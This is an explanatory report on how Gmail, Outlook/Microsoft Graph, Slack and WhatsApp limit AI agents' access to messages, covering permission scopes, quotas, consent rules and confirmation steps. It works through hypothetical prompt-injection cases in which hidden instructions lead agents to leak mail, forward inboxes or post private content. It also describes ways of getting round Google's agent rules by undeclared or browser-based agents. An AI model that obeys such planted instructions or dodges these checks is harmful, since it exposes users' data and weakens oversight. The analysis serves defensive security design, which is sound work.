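On the free Standard tier, a project can make 5,000 MCP requests a day for each Workspace product. Projects that need more can join the paid Scaled tier. From 1 April 2027, Google will charge projects on the Scaled tier for every MCP request to Gmail, Calendar and Drive.

The free limit is generous for one person but small for a public service, because all users of a project share it. If an assistant has 1,000 active users, each gets an average of five Gmail requests a day, and the question about Ariel's email uses two of them. The older API allowed much more in May. An app could fetch 150 conversations a minute for one user, enough to reach the new daily limit of 5,000 in about 33 minutes. Google will be asking agents to move from that API to a route with a much smaller free quota.

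The difference is clearest in Drive. On the Scaled tier, conventional apps that share a billing account will get 20 million of the simplest Drive requests a day free, plus separate allowances for more demanding ones, but an agent using the Drive MCP server will get no free allowance. Google says some of the agent's failed tool calls will also be charged, because the server reports the error inside a response that the billing system counts as successful. An agent that keeps retrying a broken request could therefore run up a bill.

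Companies that build tools only for their own staff can apply for higher REST quotas without joining the Scaled tier. This exception doesn't raise their MCP quotas, so an internal agent that exceeds 5,000 requests a day in one product will have to pay.

These limits could reduce some harm, since an agent that has gone wrong can copy only as much mail as 5,000 requests allow. But they are a crude safeguard, because the limit covers the whole project and one malfunctioning agent could use up the day's requests for every other customer. The developer can also buy a higher limit.

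### Agents that don't declare themselves, and agents in browsers

Google relies first on developers to declare their agents. Developers have to select the agent setting to use the MCP servers, at least for ordinary user accounts. They don't have to select it if they use the Gmail API instead. If they register the agent as a conventional app, it can avoid both the confirmation prompts and the special quota rule.

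The addendum, according to Smith, forbids developers to disguise an agent, but Google still has to detect the disguise. App review could reveal it, but personal projects often avoid review. Google could also look for unusual patterns, such as an app that reads and answers mail all night. However, conventional automations do that too, and an agent that sends six emails a day looks much like a mail program. Google can probably enforce the rule well against established companies, which advertise their AI features and would lose a lot if Google suspended them. One person running an agent on a home computer will be harder to detect.

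The rule's definitions are broad enough to cover such people. Smith thinks a personal script that passes an inbox to a language model would plausibly count, and notes that Google has not addressed hobby use directly. A nightly backup or a script without AI is unaffected. Whether the rule applies depends on what software is behind the request, which Google's servers can't observe directly.

These rules are even harder to apply to browser agents. The addendum supplements the terms for Google's APIs, and an agent that clicks through Gmail's website doesn't connect through those APIs. One of the addendum's definitions includes any "third-party service", so Google might argue that the addendum covers a company selling such an agent. Even if that argument succeeded, the agent would not face the new identity check or the MCP confirmation prompt. Developers who find the approved route too expensive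 or too limited could build a browser agent instead.

### Objections from developers and businesses

The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reports that the announcement, made two days before Thanksgiving, provoked a backlash from business customers and developers, who complained that it could complicate building agents that use Workspace.

A service with many users will have to pay for requests that it could previously make for free. Google says more than 99% of active developers already fit within the free limits, but a hobbyist with one mailbox counts as much in that figure as a company with a million customers. The assistants most people use could easily be in the remaining 1%. Google also says its MCP tools return summaries instead of raw data, which reduces what developers spend on running their models. Whether this saving covers the new charges will depend on the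 product.

Developers will also depend more on Google's choice of tools. Smith gives the example of an agent that drafts a reply and tries to revise it after the user comments. Without partner access, the agent can't edit the draft, so it has to create a new one and leave the old one behind. The Gmail server also can't download attachments, which rules out an assistant that files invoices. Before the new rule, developers could fill such gaps with the ordinary API, but from February, doing so with an agent will breach the terms. Google says it will keep improving the tools and that its built-in controls will make app verification and security assessments easier. The February deadline falls 69 days after the announcement.

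The rules also seem to favour Google's own assistant, Gemini. The addendum prohibits developers from using Workspace data to build a competing Workspace product, and the limit on stored indexes makes it harder for an outside assistant to answer questions about years of correspondence. The new confirmation rules apply to external agents, while Gemini has separate safeguards. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes these safeguards, which include a second AI system that evaluates Gemini's proposed actions and is designed to require confirmation before high-impact ones. Google asks for human approval in both cases, but it controls the whole of Gemini's system and doesn't need to rely on another company's client to show the prompt.

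Security is a good reason to put a confirmation step between an agent and a mailbox, but a weaker reason to reserve the sending tools for partners, since the server could require confirmation from any developer's users. Google may be cautious because it can't verify that an unfamiliar client shows the confirmation form, and partners are easier to inspect. If so, Google could publish the requirements and let smaller developers try to meet them.

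## Outlook: Microsoft's mail permissions and their reach across an organisation

Apps access Outlook mailboxes through Microsoft Graph, the API for Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other workplace services. Unlike Gmail's API, Graph has a permission that lets an app write drafts but not send them. But Graph also has application permissions that cover every mailbox in an organisation unless an administrator restricts them.

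| Permission | What an app can do for a signed-in user | Application form |
|---|---|---|
| `Mail.ReadBasic` | Read messages, except the body, preview, attachments and extended properties | Yes |
| `Mail.Read` | Read the user's mailbox | Yes |
| `Mail.ReadWrite` | Create, read, update and delete mail, but not send it | Yes |
| `Mail.Send` | Send mail | Yes |
| `Mail.ReadBasic.Shared`, `Mail.Read.Shared`, `Mail.ReadWrite.Shared` | Do the same in any mailbox the user can open, including shared ones | No |
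| `Mail.Send.Shared` | Send mail as the user or on behalf of others | No |

Microsoft says that an app with `Mail.Send` alone can save a copy of each message it sends in the user's Sent Items folder, even though it has no permission to read or change the mailbox. If the app saves these copies, the user can notice a message they didn't write.

The shared permissions are for addresses that several employees use, such as accounts@ or support@, and are available only for work or school accounts. If an employee has permission to send on behalf of his manager, an agent that he gives `Mail.Send.Shared` can also send on the manager's behalf.

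### Drafting without sending

Suppose an agent reads customers' emails and prepares replies for an employee called Leila. With `Mail.ReadWrite`, it can leave each reply in her drafts folder for her to send. Microsoft states that this permission does "not include permission to send mail." If an instruction hidden in a customer's email causes the agent to try to send a reply itself, Graph refuses the request. An equivalent Gmail agent would need a scope that also allows sending.

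With `Mail.ReadWrite`, the agent could still delete a customer's complaint before Leila sees it, or change a draft she wrote, which she might then send without rereading. None of the permissions in the table covers drafts alone, so a developer who wants to prevent this has to request `Mail.Read` and show the suggested replies outside Outlook.

Microsoft's mail permissions protect other people from the agent better than Gmail's do, but they expose more of the user's mail. An app with only `gmail.compose` can send to anyone but can't read incoming messages.

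### Application permissions cover every mailbox

A program that emails invoices overnight has no signed-in user, so its developer would normally request `Mail.Send` as an application permission. Microsoft says this allows the program to "send mail as any user without a signed-in user". If an administrator approves the permission so that the program can send from accounts@, the program can also send as the chief executive.

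The risk increases if the company replaces this program with an AI agent that answers suppliers' questions. The agent has to read mail as well, and `Mail.Read`, when granted as an application permission, also covers every mailbox. A supplier could then email the agent a hidden instruction to search the legal department's messages and send back what it finds.

Microsoft's *Announcing Public Preview of Role Based Access Control for Applications* (2022) acknowledges that organisation-wide access "leads to over-privileged applications." The feature it introduced lets an administrator grant an app a permission for chosen mailboxes only. Microsoft fully released it in July 2023.

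### Limiting an agent to one group

Suppose a company wants an AI support agent to send mail only from the mailboxes of twelve employees in a group called Support Team. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains the commands an administrator would use. Exchange Online is the service that holds the mailboxes, and Entra ID is Microsoft's system for managing accounts and apps.

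1. The administrator creates a record in Exchange Online that points to the agent's existing identity in Entra ID.
2. They create a management scope, a filter that selects mailboxes. Here it selects the members of Support Team.
3. They assign the agent the role called "Application Mail.Send", with that scope attached.
4. They remove any organisation-wide `Mail.Send` permission that the agent has in Entra ID.
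5. They run a test command on one mailbox inside the group and one outside it.

An administrator could easily miss the fourth step, and the other steps achieve nothing without it. Exchange Online adds its own permissions to those granted in Entra ID, so an agent that keeps its organisation-wide permission can still send from any mailbox. The test in the fifth step won't reveal the mistake because it ignores Entra ID permissions. It could report that the chief executive's mailbox is out of scope while the agent can still send from it. Microsoft has promised a single view of both sets of permissions.

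Changes can also take 30 minutes to two hours to reach the app, but the test command bypasses this delay. An administrator who removes a malfunctioning agent's role may therefore see a test result confirming the removal while the agent continues to send mail.

The filter counts only direct members of the group. If Support Team contains a group called Night Shift, the agent can't send from the mailboxes of people who belong only to Night Shift. But anyone who can add members to Support Team can let the agent send from more mailboxes without changing the agent's own settings.

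Before this system, administrators granted an app the organisation-wide permission in Entra ID, then added an application access policy that restricted the app to a group. These policies still work, but they restrict only permissions granted in Entra ID, not roles granted in Exchange Online. In one of Microsoft's examples, an app can read every mailbox because a policy limits its Entra ID permission to a group that includes mailbox A, while its Exchange Online role covers all mailboxes except A.

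Microsoft tells administrators to move from the old system to the new one by assigning the limited role, then removing the organisation-wide permission, and finally deleting the old policy. If they deleted the policy before removing the permission, the app would have access to every mailbox in the meantime.

Practitioners differ on how hard this is. Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Use RBAC for Applications to Control App Use of the Mail.Send Permission* calls the new system "really quite straightforward" once an administrator gets used to it. But its examples are typed commands, which no one at a small company may be comfortable using. The older policies have the same problem. Sharma (2026), a moderator on Microsoft's question-and-answer site, told a user in May that neither of the main administration websites could be used to create one. He suggested delegated permissions instead, which would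 restrict an agent to mailboxes its user can already open.

An administrator who limits `Mail.Send` also has to check for `SMTP.SendAsApp`, a separate permission to send through the older SMTP protocol. According to Microsoft's *SMTP onboarding to App Role Based Access Control* (2025), administrators used to have to assign this permission one mailbox at a time but can now limit it to a group.

### Limiting the recipients

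The support agent can now send from only twelve mailboxes, but it can still write to anyone. To limit the recipients, guidance on Microsoft's Learn site suggests that the administrator give the agent a dedicated mailbox, restrict the app to it, and create a mail flow rule that allows messages from that mailbox to reach only certain recipients. Exchange Online applies the rule to the message itself, whatever the agent's token allows.

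This would work well for an agent with a narrow job, such as sending stock alerts to five warehouse managers. It should also work if the agent sends through Outlook's website, because the message still passes through Exchange Online. It suits a personal assistant less well, because if Leila's agent sends from her own mailbox, a rule restricting that mailbox also applies to Leila.

### Who can approve an agent

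Graph requires an administrator's approval for application permissions but not for delegated mail permissions, although an organisation's own policy may require it for those too. Microsoft maintains a default policy, which new organisations start with and existing ones can adopt.

Microsoft's *Manage app consent policies* lists the permissions that employees can't approve for themselves under this default. In March 2026 the list included `Mail.ReadBasic`, `Mail.Read`, `Mail.ReadWrite` and their shared versions, along with access through IMAP and POP. It did not include `Mail.Send` or `Mail.Send.Shared`. An employee therefore needed an administrator's approval for an app that could read only subject lines and other basic details, but not for one that could send email in the employee's name.

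Microsoft's *Upcoming secure-by-default changes for Exchange APIs* (2026) announced additions to the list for June and July. These cover contacts, tasks and information about the people a user works with, but do not include `Mail.Send`.

This is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's own advice on consent phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into approving a malicious app. Microsoft lists `Mail.Send` among the permissions it has seen attackers misuse this way, but specifically leaves out `Mail.ReadBasic`.

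The default policy does catch AI assistants that read mail, but it has several exceptions:

- Employees can still approve some popular mail programs, including Apple Mail, Spark Email, eM Client and Thunderbird. *Manage App Consent Policies* (2026), which tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation, shows that this exception was still there in August.
- The 2026 additions don't affect permissions that employees have already granted. An agent that could read someone's contacts in May could still read them in August without an administrator's approval.
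- Organisations with their own policies keep them. If several policies apply to one employee, a single policy that allows the app is enough, so an administrator can't block an app just by adding a stricter policy.

Personal Outlook.com accounts have no administrator. The account's owner can approve all four of the main mail permissions, including `Mail.Send`.

### Agent identities

Microsoft's block on high-risk permissions for registered AI agents is part of Entra Agent ID, which gives agents their own identities. If a developer lists a blocked permission when registering an agent, Entra ID rejects the request with an error. The block is stricter than the consent policy because even an administrator can't grant the permission.

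The block helps only with permissions that no agent should have. An agent that answers email needs permission to send, and a rule about permissions can't distinguish a good reply from a bad one. Google's confirmation step applies to individual emails, so it can stop a bad reply from an agent that is allowed to send, as long as the user reads the prompt.

### Other permissions that can reach people

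An agent without `Mail.Send` can probably still email outsiders if it has `Calendars.ReadWrite`, which lets an app create events, because Outlook normally emails an invitation to each invitee. An agent can do the same through Google Calendar.

`MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` lets an app change a user's mailbox settings. Microsoft states that it doesn't include sending mail, but it appears to let an app use Graph to create Outlook rules that forward incoming mail automatically. Microsoft also lists it among the permissions misused in consent phishing. If an attacker tricked an agent into creating a forwarding rule, Outlook could keep sending the attacker copies of new mail even after the user had revoked the agent's access. An organisation can prevent this by blocking automatic forwarding to outside addresses.

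Only an organisation's administrators can grant Google's scope for forwarding rules. Under Microsoft's default policy, employees need an administrator's approval for both `Calendars.ReadWrite` and `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite`.

A few permissions that seem unrelated to email are even more powerful. Microsoft warns that an app with `AppRoleAssignment.ReadWrite.All` can grant itself more privileges. An IT-support agent with this permission could give itself `Mail.Send` for the whole organisation. `Application.ReadWrite.All` lets an app manage other apps' credentials and act as those apps, so an agent with it could send mail as the invoice program. Both permissions require an administrator's approval, but an administrator checking for email access may not recognise the risk.

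### Exchange Web Services and its retirement

Exchange Web Services (EWS), an API that Microsoft built nearly 20 years ago, offers apps much less choice. Microsoft describes its application permission as "full access to all mailboxes." Microsoft says most EWS apps use only a handful of the API's functions. For example, an app that needed only to read calendars and add contacts still had to request permission for everything else, including sending mail. An administrator can now restrict the app to certain mailboxes, but not to certain functions.

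Redmond (2026) writes in *Exchange Web Services Enters the Final Mile* that attackers used EWS to take data from Microsoft's own systems in the Midnight Blizzard attack of January 2024. He sees this as a good reason to retire EWS.

In February 2026, Microsoft published a plan to start turning EWS off on 1 October for organisations that had not chosen to keep it. Administrators can turn it back on until 1 April 2027, when Microsoft plans to shut it down permanently, with no exceptions. Redmond reported on 23 October that the retirement was on schedule. But Microsoft's *Review and configure EWSAllowedAppIDs before Exchange Web Services access changes* gives late June 2027 as the expected end of the rollout for one of the temporary controls, almost three months after the shutdown date.

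That control is a list of the apps that may keep using EWS. Microsoft planned to fill it in for organisations that hadn't made their own, based on which apps were using EWS, and warned that it might include apps that administrators didn't know about. An agent that an employee had connected without telling anyone could therefore be approved. The list also doesn't limit what an approved app can do. Administrators can avoid the list with a different setting that restores EWS for every app until April.

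Some organisations will have good reasons to turn EWS back on. Sellers (2026), in *Microsoft is now disabling Exchange Web Services (EWS) by default*, notes that Apple's Mail and Calendar apps for the Mac still relied on it for Microsoft 365 work accounts. EWS will remain in Exchange Server, the version of Exchange that organisations run on their own machines.

Once EWS is gone, developers of apps for Exchange Online will be able to limit their requests to the Graph permissions they need. But a developer in a hurry can still request `Mail.ReadWrite` and `Mail.Send` together, and Microsoft's newer system has a role that combines them with write access to calendars, contacts and mailbox settings.

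### How many people an agent could reach

Exchange Online lets one mailbox send 30 messages a minute and reach 10,000 recipients in 24 hours, according to the University of Pittsburgh's *Understanding Microsoft Exchange Online Limits*. A single message can have up to 1,000 recipients, and administrators can change that number. An agent could therefore reach the daily limit in under a minute with ten messages, or in about five and a half hours if it wrote to each person separately. The daily limit is more than three times that of a paid Google Workspace account.

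An agent with the application form of `Mail.Send` can use the daily recipient allowance of every mailbox in an organisation. In a company with 500 mailboxes, at 10,000 recipients each, that is 5 million recipients a day. Microsoft also limits how many outside recipients an organisation can reach in a day, which would stop an agent writing to customers well before it reached that total. The limit is 5,000 for organisations on a trial. For others it depends on the number of email licences, with each extra licence adding less than the one before. Microsoft may impose tighter restrictions if it notices suspicious sending.

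The organisation-wide limit doesn't apply to messages to colleagues. If the agent used every mailbox's allowance to write to the company's 500 employees, each could receive 10,000 emails in a day. Restricting the agent to the twelve mailboxes in Support Team would reduce that to 240 emails each.

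## Slack: posting as an app, posting as a person, and limits on reading

Slack, the workplace messaging service, divides its permissions more finely than Gmail or Outlook. An app needs separate scopes to read public channels, private channels and direct messages, and another to post. It usually has to belong to the channel as well. Since May 2025, Slack has also reduced how fast some outside apps can read old messages, so those apps can now post much faster than they can read.

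### Scopes for reading and posting

Slack's *Scopes* lists the permissions that an app can request. These are the main ones for messages:

| Scope | What an app can do with it |
|---|---|
| `channels:history` | Read messages in public channels |
| `groups:history` | Read messages in private channels |
| `im:history` | Read direct messages |
| `mpim:history` | Read group direct messages |
| `chat:write` | Post messages |
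| `chat:write.public` | Post in public channels it hasn't joined |
| `chat:write.customize` | Change the name and picture on its messages |
| `channels:join` | Join public channels |
| `incoming-webhook` | Post to one channel chosen at installation |

Suppose a company wants an agent to answer questions in a public channel, #it-help. The agent needs `channels:history` to read the questions and `chat:write` to answer them. Without the other history scopes, it can't read private channels or direct messages, even if someone adds it to one. If the company only wants a daily summary of the questions, the developer can leave out `chat:write`.

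However, Slack has only one basic scope for posting, `chat:write`. An agent uses it both to answer a question in #it-help and to send the chief executive a direct message.

### Channel membership

An app acting under its own identity can read only the conversations it belongs to, even with the right scope, according to Slack's *conversations.history method*. It can generally post only in those conversations too. If nobody adds the #it-help agent to the finance team's private channel, it can't read or post there. The ordinary sending permissions in Gmail and Outlook have no such limit.

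Membership is a weaker limit in public channels. An app with `chat:write.public` can post in any of them without joining, and an app with `channels:join` can add itself to them. A developer who wants to confine an agent to #it-help has to leave out both scopes.

It also does little to protect individual employees. According to Slack's *chat.postMessage method*, an app can start a direct conversation by giving a person's user ID in place of a channel. Slack returns an error if the app doesn't have permission to message that person. The app normally can't post in a conversation between two other people, but it can if one of them uses the app's shortcut or command there.

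Administrators can add their own limits. For example, if they make a channel read-only, Slack will reject an agent's message even though the agent's token includes `chat:write`.

Slack gives workflows, the automated sequences that people run inside it, narrower access that is tied to a particular task. Slack's *Tokens* describes a workflow token that lasts at most 15 minutes and expires earlier if the step finishes. The token can give the workflow access to a private channel that its bot hasn't joined, but only if the person who started the workflow is a member and the channel is either where the workflow started or one that the person picked in a form.

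### Webhooks that post to one channel

An incoming webhook is a web address that a program can use to post in a single Slack channel. The person who installs the app chooses the channel, and must already belong to it if it is private. Slack's *Sending messages using incoming webhooks* states that the program can't change the channel, or the name and icon shown with its messages. The program also can't read anything through the webhook.

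This would suit an agent that posts sales figures in #sales every morning. If someone plants an instruction in the sales data, the agent might post something false or confidential in #sales, but it can't use the webhook to post anywhere else. It also can't delete a bad message with it, so someone else would have to do that.

Anyone who has the address can post with it. Slack searches for addresses that have leaked online and revokes them.

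Adding a small feature can undo some of this protection. To reply under its own morning message, the agent needs that message's identifier, which the webhook doesn't return. Slack suggests, as one option, looking it up in the channel's history, which requires a history scope. An app that could previously only post could then also read the channel.

### Whose name appears on a message

Slack issues bot tokens, which represent the app, and user tokens, which represent a person. If the #it-help agent posts with a bot token, employees see the app's name. Slack describes actions taken with a user token as performed "as if by the user themselves". If an employee called Marek gives an assistant a user token, its messages appear under his name, so a colleague who receives a promise from the assistant will probably assume that Marek made it.

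A user token can also reach more conversations. With the right history scopes, it lets an app read every public channel, as well as all the private conversations the user belongs to. Slack's *Migrating classic apps* advises developers to restrict or avoid user token scopes where possible. Bot tokens are also more practical because they keep working after the employee who installed the app leaves.

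Slack used to have separate scopes for posting as the person who had authorised an app (`chat:write:user`) and posting as the app itself (`chat:write:bot`), according to Slack's *Legacy OAuth scopes*. Developers could also set the author in each request. If they didn't, Slack chose the author based on the app's permissions.

In January 2018, Slack replaced `chat:write:user` with plain `chat:write` in a trial of a new type of app, according to Slack's *The right chat:write for workspace token apps*. It later retired that type of app but made `chat:write` the only basic posting scope for all new apps, and the token now determines a message's author. Slack's reason is that apps nearly always act for themselves, so the scope doesn't need to specify whose point of view the app takes.

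This is simpler for developers, but the scope's name no longer shows who will appear to have written the message. An administrator who sees `chat:write` in a request has to check whether it applies to a bot token or a user token. AI assistants also weaken Slack's reason for the change, since many are meant to act for a particular person.

With the `chat:write.customize` scope, a bot can also put a person's name and photo on a message, making it look as though that person wrote it. Slack tells developers to do this only after the person has taken some action and with clear warning, but an agent that has the scope could ignore that rule. The app can't delete a message it posted while impersonating someone.

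Some older bots have much broader permissions. Before Slack introduced separate scopes for bots, a single `bot` scope covered many kinds of access, and bots could post in any public channel without joining it. *Migrating classic apps* states that Slack has paused its plan to end support for these older apps and that they will keep working for the foreseeable future, though one of Slack's guides still gives November 2026 as the end of support.

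### The 2025 limit on reading

On 29 May 2025, Slack reduced how fast some apps can read message history. Apps could previously make at least 50 requests a minute for the messages in a channel, and the same number for the replies in a thread. Slack lowered each limit to one request a minute, with at most 15 messages per request (*Rate limit changes for non-Marketplace apps*, 2025).

The lower limit applies to commercially distributed apps that Slack has not approved for its app store, the Slack Marketplace. Slack also counts a vendor as distributing an app if the vendor gives customers a template for building their own app that connects to its product. Apps that a company builds for its own use keep the higher limit.

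Slack first planned to apply the lower limit to existing installations on 2 September 2025, then postponed this to 3 March 2026. The current version of the page exempts them altogether, as do Slack's *Rate limits* page and the reference page for the history method. The exemption covers each installation separately, so if a vendor's unlisted app was in one customer's workspace before 29 May 2025 and another customer installed it in June 2025, only the second customer gets the lower limit.

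The old dates have caused confusion. Dust, which sells AI assistants to businesses, warned customers in July 2025 that they would lose the higher limit if they reinstalled its Slack app. It also stopped importing Slack messages for new customers. *Slack Just Throttled Your OpenClaw Agent. You Probably Haven't Noticed Yet*, a post on the programmers' site DEV Community, claims that the limit took effect for most OpenClaw agents on 3 March, but Slack's current pages contradict this. An app that someone registers only for their own workspace is probably internal anyway, and the limit never covered internal apps.

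Slack has not always told these apps apart. On 26 September 2025, a bug caused it to apply rate limits to customers' internal apps for about three hours, according to Slack's *Trouble with custom apps* (2025).

### Reading 3,000 messages and posting 3,000

Slack generally lets an app post one message a second in each channel. The limit on reading makes a large difference to how long these two jobs take:

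| App | Time to read 3,000 messages from one channel | Time to post 3,000 messages in one channel |
|---|---|---|
| New installation of an unlisted commercial app | 200 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Marketplace or internal app | Under a minute | 50 minutes |

The reading times leave out replies in threads, which take separate requests. The figure for Marketplace and internal apps assumes 200 messages per request, the most that Slack recommends.

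An app can also post faster than the table suggests. Slack allows short bursts, and the app can post in several channels at once, up to "several hundred messages per minute" across the workspace. If that means 300, an agent could send a direct message to each of a company's 500 employees in under two minutes.

These limits apply to the number of messages, regardless of how many people can read each one. If 5,000 employees belong to #general, an agent could stay within the limits and still show all of them a false announcement with one post.

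The reading limit also mainly affects old messages. An app can still receive new ones through Slack's Events API, which notifies it of activity in a channel. Slack delivers up to 30,000 of these events an hour to each app in a workspace, so an unlisted agent can follow a busy channel as people write in it, but would need hours to catch up on last year's discussions.

### Slack's reasons and its critics

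Slack says it made the change because more powerful AI systems increase the risks to customers' data. It wanted to stop apps it hadn't checked from copying large numbers of messages. It also argues that copying messages into an outside index can undermine Slack's own access controls. For example, an employee who leaves a private channel can no longer read it in Slack, but an outside search tool might still show them its messages.

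The new terms of service went further than the rate limit. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) says they prohibit bulk exports, lasting copies or indexes, and the use of the data in large language models. The last prohibition can't cover every use, because Slack's *Using the Real-time Search API* tells developers to give search results to a language model as context. Slack does explicitly prohibit using the data to train one.

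McLaughlin and Palazzolo reported in *Salesforce Blocks AI Rivals From Using Slack Data* that Slack had stopped other software firms from searching or storing messages, even when their customers allowed it. One of those firms, the workplace AI search company Glean, told customers in an email that the change was "hampering your ability to use your data with your chosen enterprise AI platform," according to CX Today's *Salesforce Blocks Competitors from Using Slack Data*. Reuters' *Salesforce blocks AI rivals from using Slack data* says the move suggests Salesforce wants to use the data for its own purposes, such as new AI products.

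The security argument is stronger for the rate limit than for the ban on storage. Vendors that pass Slack's review avoid the rate limit, but they still can't keep a lasting index, even for a customer who wants one. A company's own app can read up to about 1,000 messages per request without Marketplace review. Slack could reply that a vendor holding many companies' messages is a more attractive target for attackers. That would justify strict security requirements, but it is harder to see why it requires a complete ban. Salesforce also has a commercial interest in keeping rivals from building a better search tool.

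Neither measure slows down posting. They may prevent an outside agent from copying a company's archive, but they don't stop an agent from sending the wrong information to its users' colleagues.

### Marketplace review and administrators' approval

Slack reviews Marketplace apps for free, checking each app's security and considering whether it needs each scope for what it does. Reviewers also install and test a version of the app. A published app can request only the scopes Slack has approved, so a developer whose summariser passed review without `chat:write` has to resubmit it before adding a posting feature. Slack says it doesn't certify or endorse the apps it lists.

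New vendors may find it difficult to qualify for Slack's Marketplace. Slack (2026) says that since July 2026 an app has needed at least ten installations on active workspaces when its developer submits it, and must keep them throughout the review. A start-up selling an AI search tool therefore has to find ten customers while its app can read only 15 old messages a minute from a channel. Even after accepting an app, Slack can end its listing at its own discretion with ten days' notice under the Marketplace agreement.

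Workspace administrators can also approve or refuse individual apps. They know more than Slack's reviewers about whether an agent belongs in their company, but they can't inspect a vendor's systems as easily.

### The tools Slack offers AI agents

In early 2026, Slack (2026) announced the release of its own MCP server. Agents can use it to search messages and files, read channels and threads, and send or schedule messages. In May, Slack (2026) added tools that let an agent react to messages and start channels, group chats and direct conversations for its user.

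Slack's server lets any eligible app with `chat:write` send messages, whereas Google's Gmail server reserves its sending tools for partners. Slack's server uses user tokens, so messages go out in the user's name. An assistant connected to both services might only be able to draft an email to a customer, but could post in #general as its user straight away.

Only internal apps and apps in the Marketplace can use the server. Slack requires each app to have a fixed ID, so that administrators can approve the app and Slack can link requests to it. The company can also check the agent's activity in its audit logs. If a developer has restricted the app to certain internet addresses, Slack rejects requests from anywhere else, which makes a stolen token less useful.

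Slack applies the same rate limits to its MCP tools as to ordinary API requests. An agent can read from channels at least 50 times a minute in each workspace. At that rate, it would take 100 minutes to make 5,000 requests, which is how many Gmail requests Google allows a whole project to make for free each day.

Slack's guides to the server don't describe a confirmation step like the one Google is introducing. The server has a tool for drafting and previewing messages in the AI client, but an agent can also use the sending tool directly. Slack's table of required scopes doesn't list the drafting tool, so it is unclear whether an app can use it without `chat:write`.

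Slack provides a sample agent for developers to copy. When a user opens a chat with the agent, it offers to post a message in #general on their behalf. The sample code includes the setting `require_approval: 'never'`, which lets OpenAI's system use Slack's tools without approval. Developers can change this setting, but if they copy the code unchanged, their agent can post in a user's name without showing the user the message first.

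The risk is greater if the agent can also search private conversations. A message in a public channel could contain a hidden instruction to find something in the user's private channels and post it publicly. Slack also warns users about connecting other MCP servers at the same time. If one of them can send email, for example, the agent could email Slack messages to people outside the company.

Developers can reduce these risks by limiting the user token to `search:read.public`, which covers only public channels, and leaving out `chat:write`. If the agent needs to post, it can use a bot token or a webhook instead. Colleagues will then see that an app wrote the message, and a webhook lets the agent post only in the channel someone chose for it.

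## WhatsApp: control over who may be messaged, and the exclusion of AI providers

Meta, which owns WhatsApp, offers an API for businesses but none for personal accounts. The API barely separates permission to read from permission to send. Its main limits depend on the recipient. A business can write freely only to someone who has contacted it in the last 24 hours, and otherwise has to use wording that Meta has approved. In January 2026, Meta also barred companies from using the API to offer general-purpose AI assistants, but it has since had to readmit them in more than 30 countries.

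### One permission for sending and receiving

A business app generally needs two permissions. `whatsapp_business_management` covers the company's phone numbers, message templates and statistics. Meta's *Permissions* states that an app needs `whatsapp_business_messaging` both to send any type of message and to receive incoming ones. Meta lists no narrower permission for an app that only sends. It also lists none for drafting, so, as with Gmail, any human check on an agent's replies depends on the developer.

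Whenever a customer writes, Meta's servers send the customer's name, phone number and text to the business's server through a webhook, the opposite direction to Slack's webhooks. Developers choose which kinds of webhook their app receives, so they could build an app that only sends by leaving out the `messages` kind. But this is a setting, and the app's token would still allow it to receive messages. The `messages` webhook also reports whether the app's own messages arrived, so an app can't get delivery reports without also getting customers' replies.

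According to Meta's *WhatsApp webhooks*, the management permission is enough for every webhook except those for messages and calls. The webhooks it covers include one that copies a small business's past chats to its software provider, and one that reports messages the business sends from its own phone. Read literally, this would let an app with only the management permission see some conversations without being able to reply, though Meta doesn't present it as a read-only option.

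A company that builds an agent for its own WhatsApp number doesn't need to go through Meta's App Review, but a provider that connects its clients' accounts does. Meta asks providers for a written description of how they use each permission and for a screen recording, for example of the app sending and receiving a message.

### Who a business may write to

A furniture shop in Lisbon wants an AI agent to answer customers' questions and remind them of deliveries. Meta's *WhatsApp Business Messaging Policy* requires people to have given the shop their number or username and to have agreed to receive messages (an opt-in) before the agent contacts them.

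The shop decides how to collect opt-ins, and Meta says it may review the process afterwards, using feedback from recipients. The sample request in Meta's *About the WhatsApp Business Platform* includes a phone number and a message but no proof of consent. An agent given a bought list of numbers could probably start messaging them, and Meta might learn of the problem only when people complained.

Meta controls phone calls more tightly. A business has to ask the person for permission to call, and Meta allows at most one such request in 24 hours and two in seven days. The count resets after a connected call. If the person misses or rejects four calls in a row, Meta automatically revokes the permission.

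When a customer messages or calls the shop, a 24-hour window opens, and each new message from the customer restarts it. During the window, the agent can send that customer any message. Outside it, the agent can send only a template, which is a message that the shop has written in advance and that, in most cases, Meta has approved. Meta can enforce this limit itself because it knows when the customer last wrote.

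Unlike an agent with permission to send email, the shop's agent can't write freely to a stranger whose details appear in a hidden instruction. But an attacker can message the shop first, which opens a window for the agent to reply. The agent could then send the attacker another customer's address, if it has access to one. Meta's policy forbids businesses to pass information from one customer's chat to another customer, but the shop has to build its own safeguard against this.

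Templates give an agent much less freedom. The shop might write one that says an order will arrive on a certain date, with blanks for the order and the date. The agent could fill in the wrong date, but it could not easily turn the message into a demand for payment. An agent that also has the management permission can submit new templates, although Meta can review and reject them. The shop has no reason to give that permission to an agent that only answers questions.

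Meta allows automated replies during the 24-hour window if the business also offers a clear way to get further help. This can be a transfer to a human, but a phone number, an email address or a support form is enough, so nobody at the business has to watch the agent's conversations.

### From 250 people a day to no limit

Meta also limits how many different people a business can message in any 24-hour period, not counting replies sent inside the 24-hour window. Since October 2025, Meta has applied this limit to a company's whole business portfolio, the account that holds all its Meta assets, so the shop can't raise its limit by adding phone numbers.

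The shop's progress would look like this, based on Meta's *Messaging Limits*:

1. Meta approves the delivery reminder. The shop has a new portfolio, so it can send the reminder to 250 people a day.
2. The shop verifies its business with Meta. It could instead send 2,000 well-rated template messages to different people within 30 days, which would take at least eight days at 250 a day.
3. Meta analyses the quality of the shop's messages and, if it is satisfied, raises the limit to 2,000.
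4. The shop messages at least 1,000 people within a week and keeps its quality high. Meta raises the limit to 10,000 within six hours.
5. The limit rises to 100,000, and then disappears, in the same way.

By default, each phone number can send 80 messages a second. An agent could therefore use up most of these limits before anyone noticed a mistake, unless Meta held some of the messages back:

| Limit on people in 24 hours | What the business must do to reach the next level | Time to use the whole limit |
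|---|---|---|
| 250 | Verify the business or build a record of good messages | About 3 seconds |
| 2,000 | Use at least half the limit within 7 days, with high quality | 25 seconds |
| 10,000 | The same | About 2 minutes |
| 100,000 | The same | About 21 minutes |
| None | – | 6.9 million messages a day from one number |

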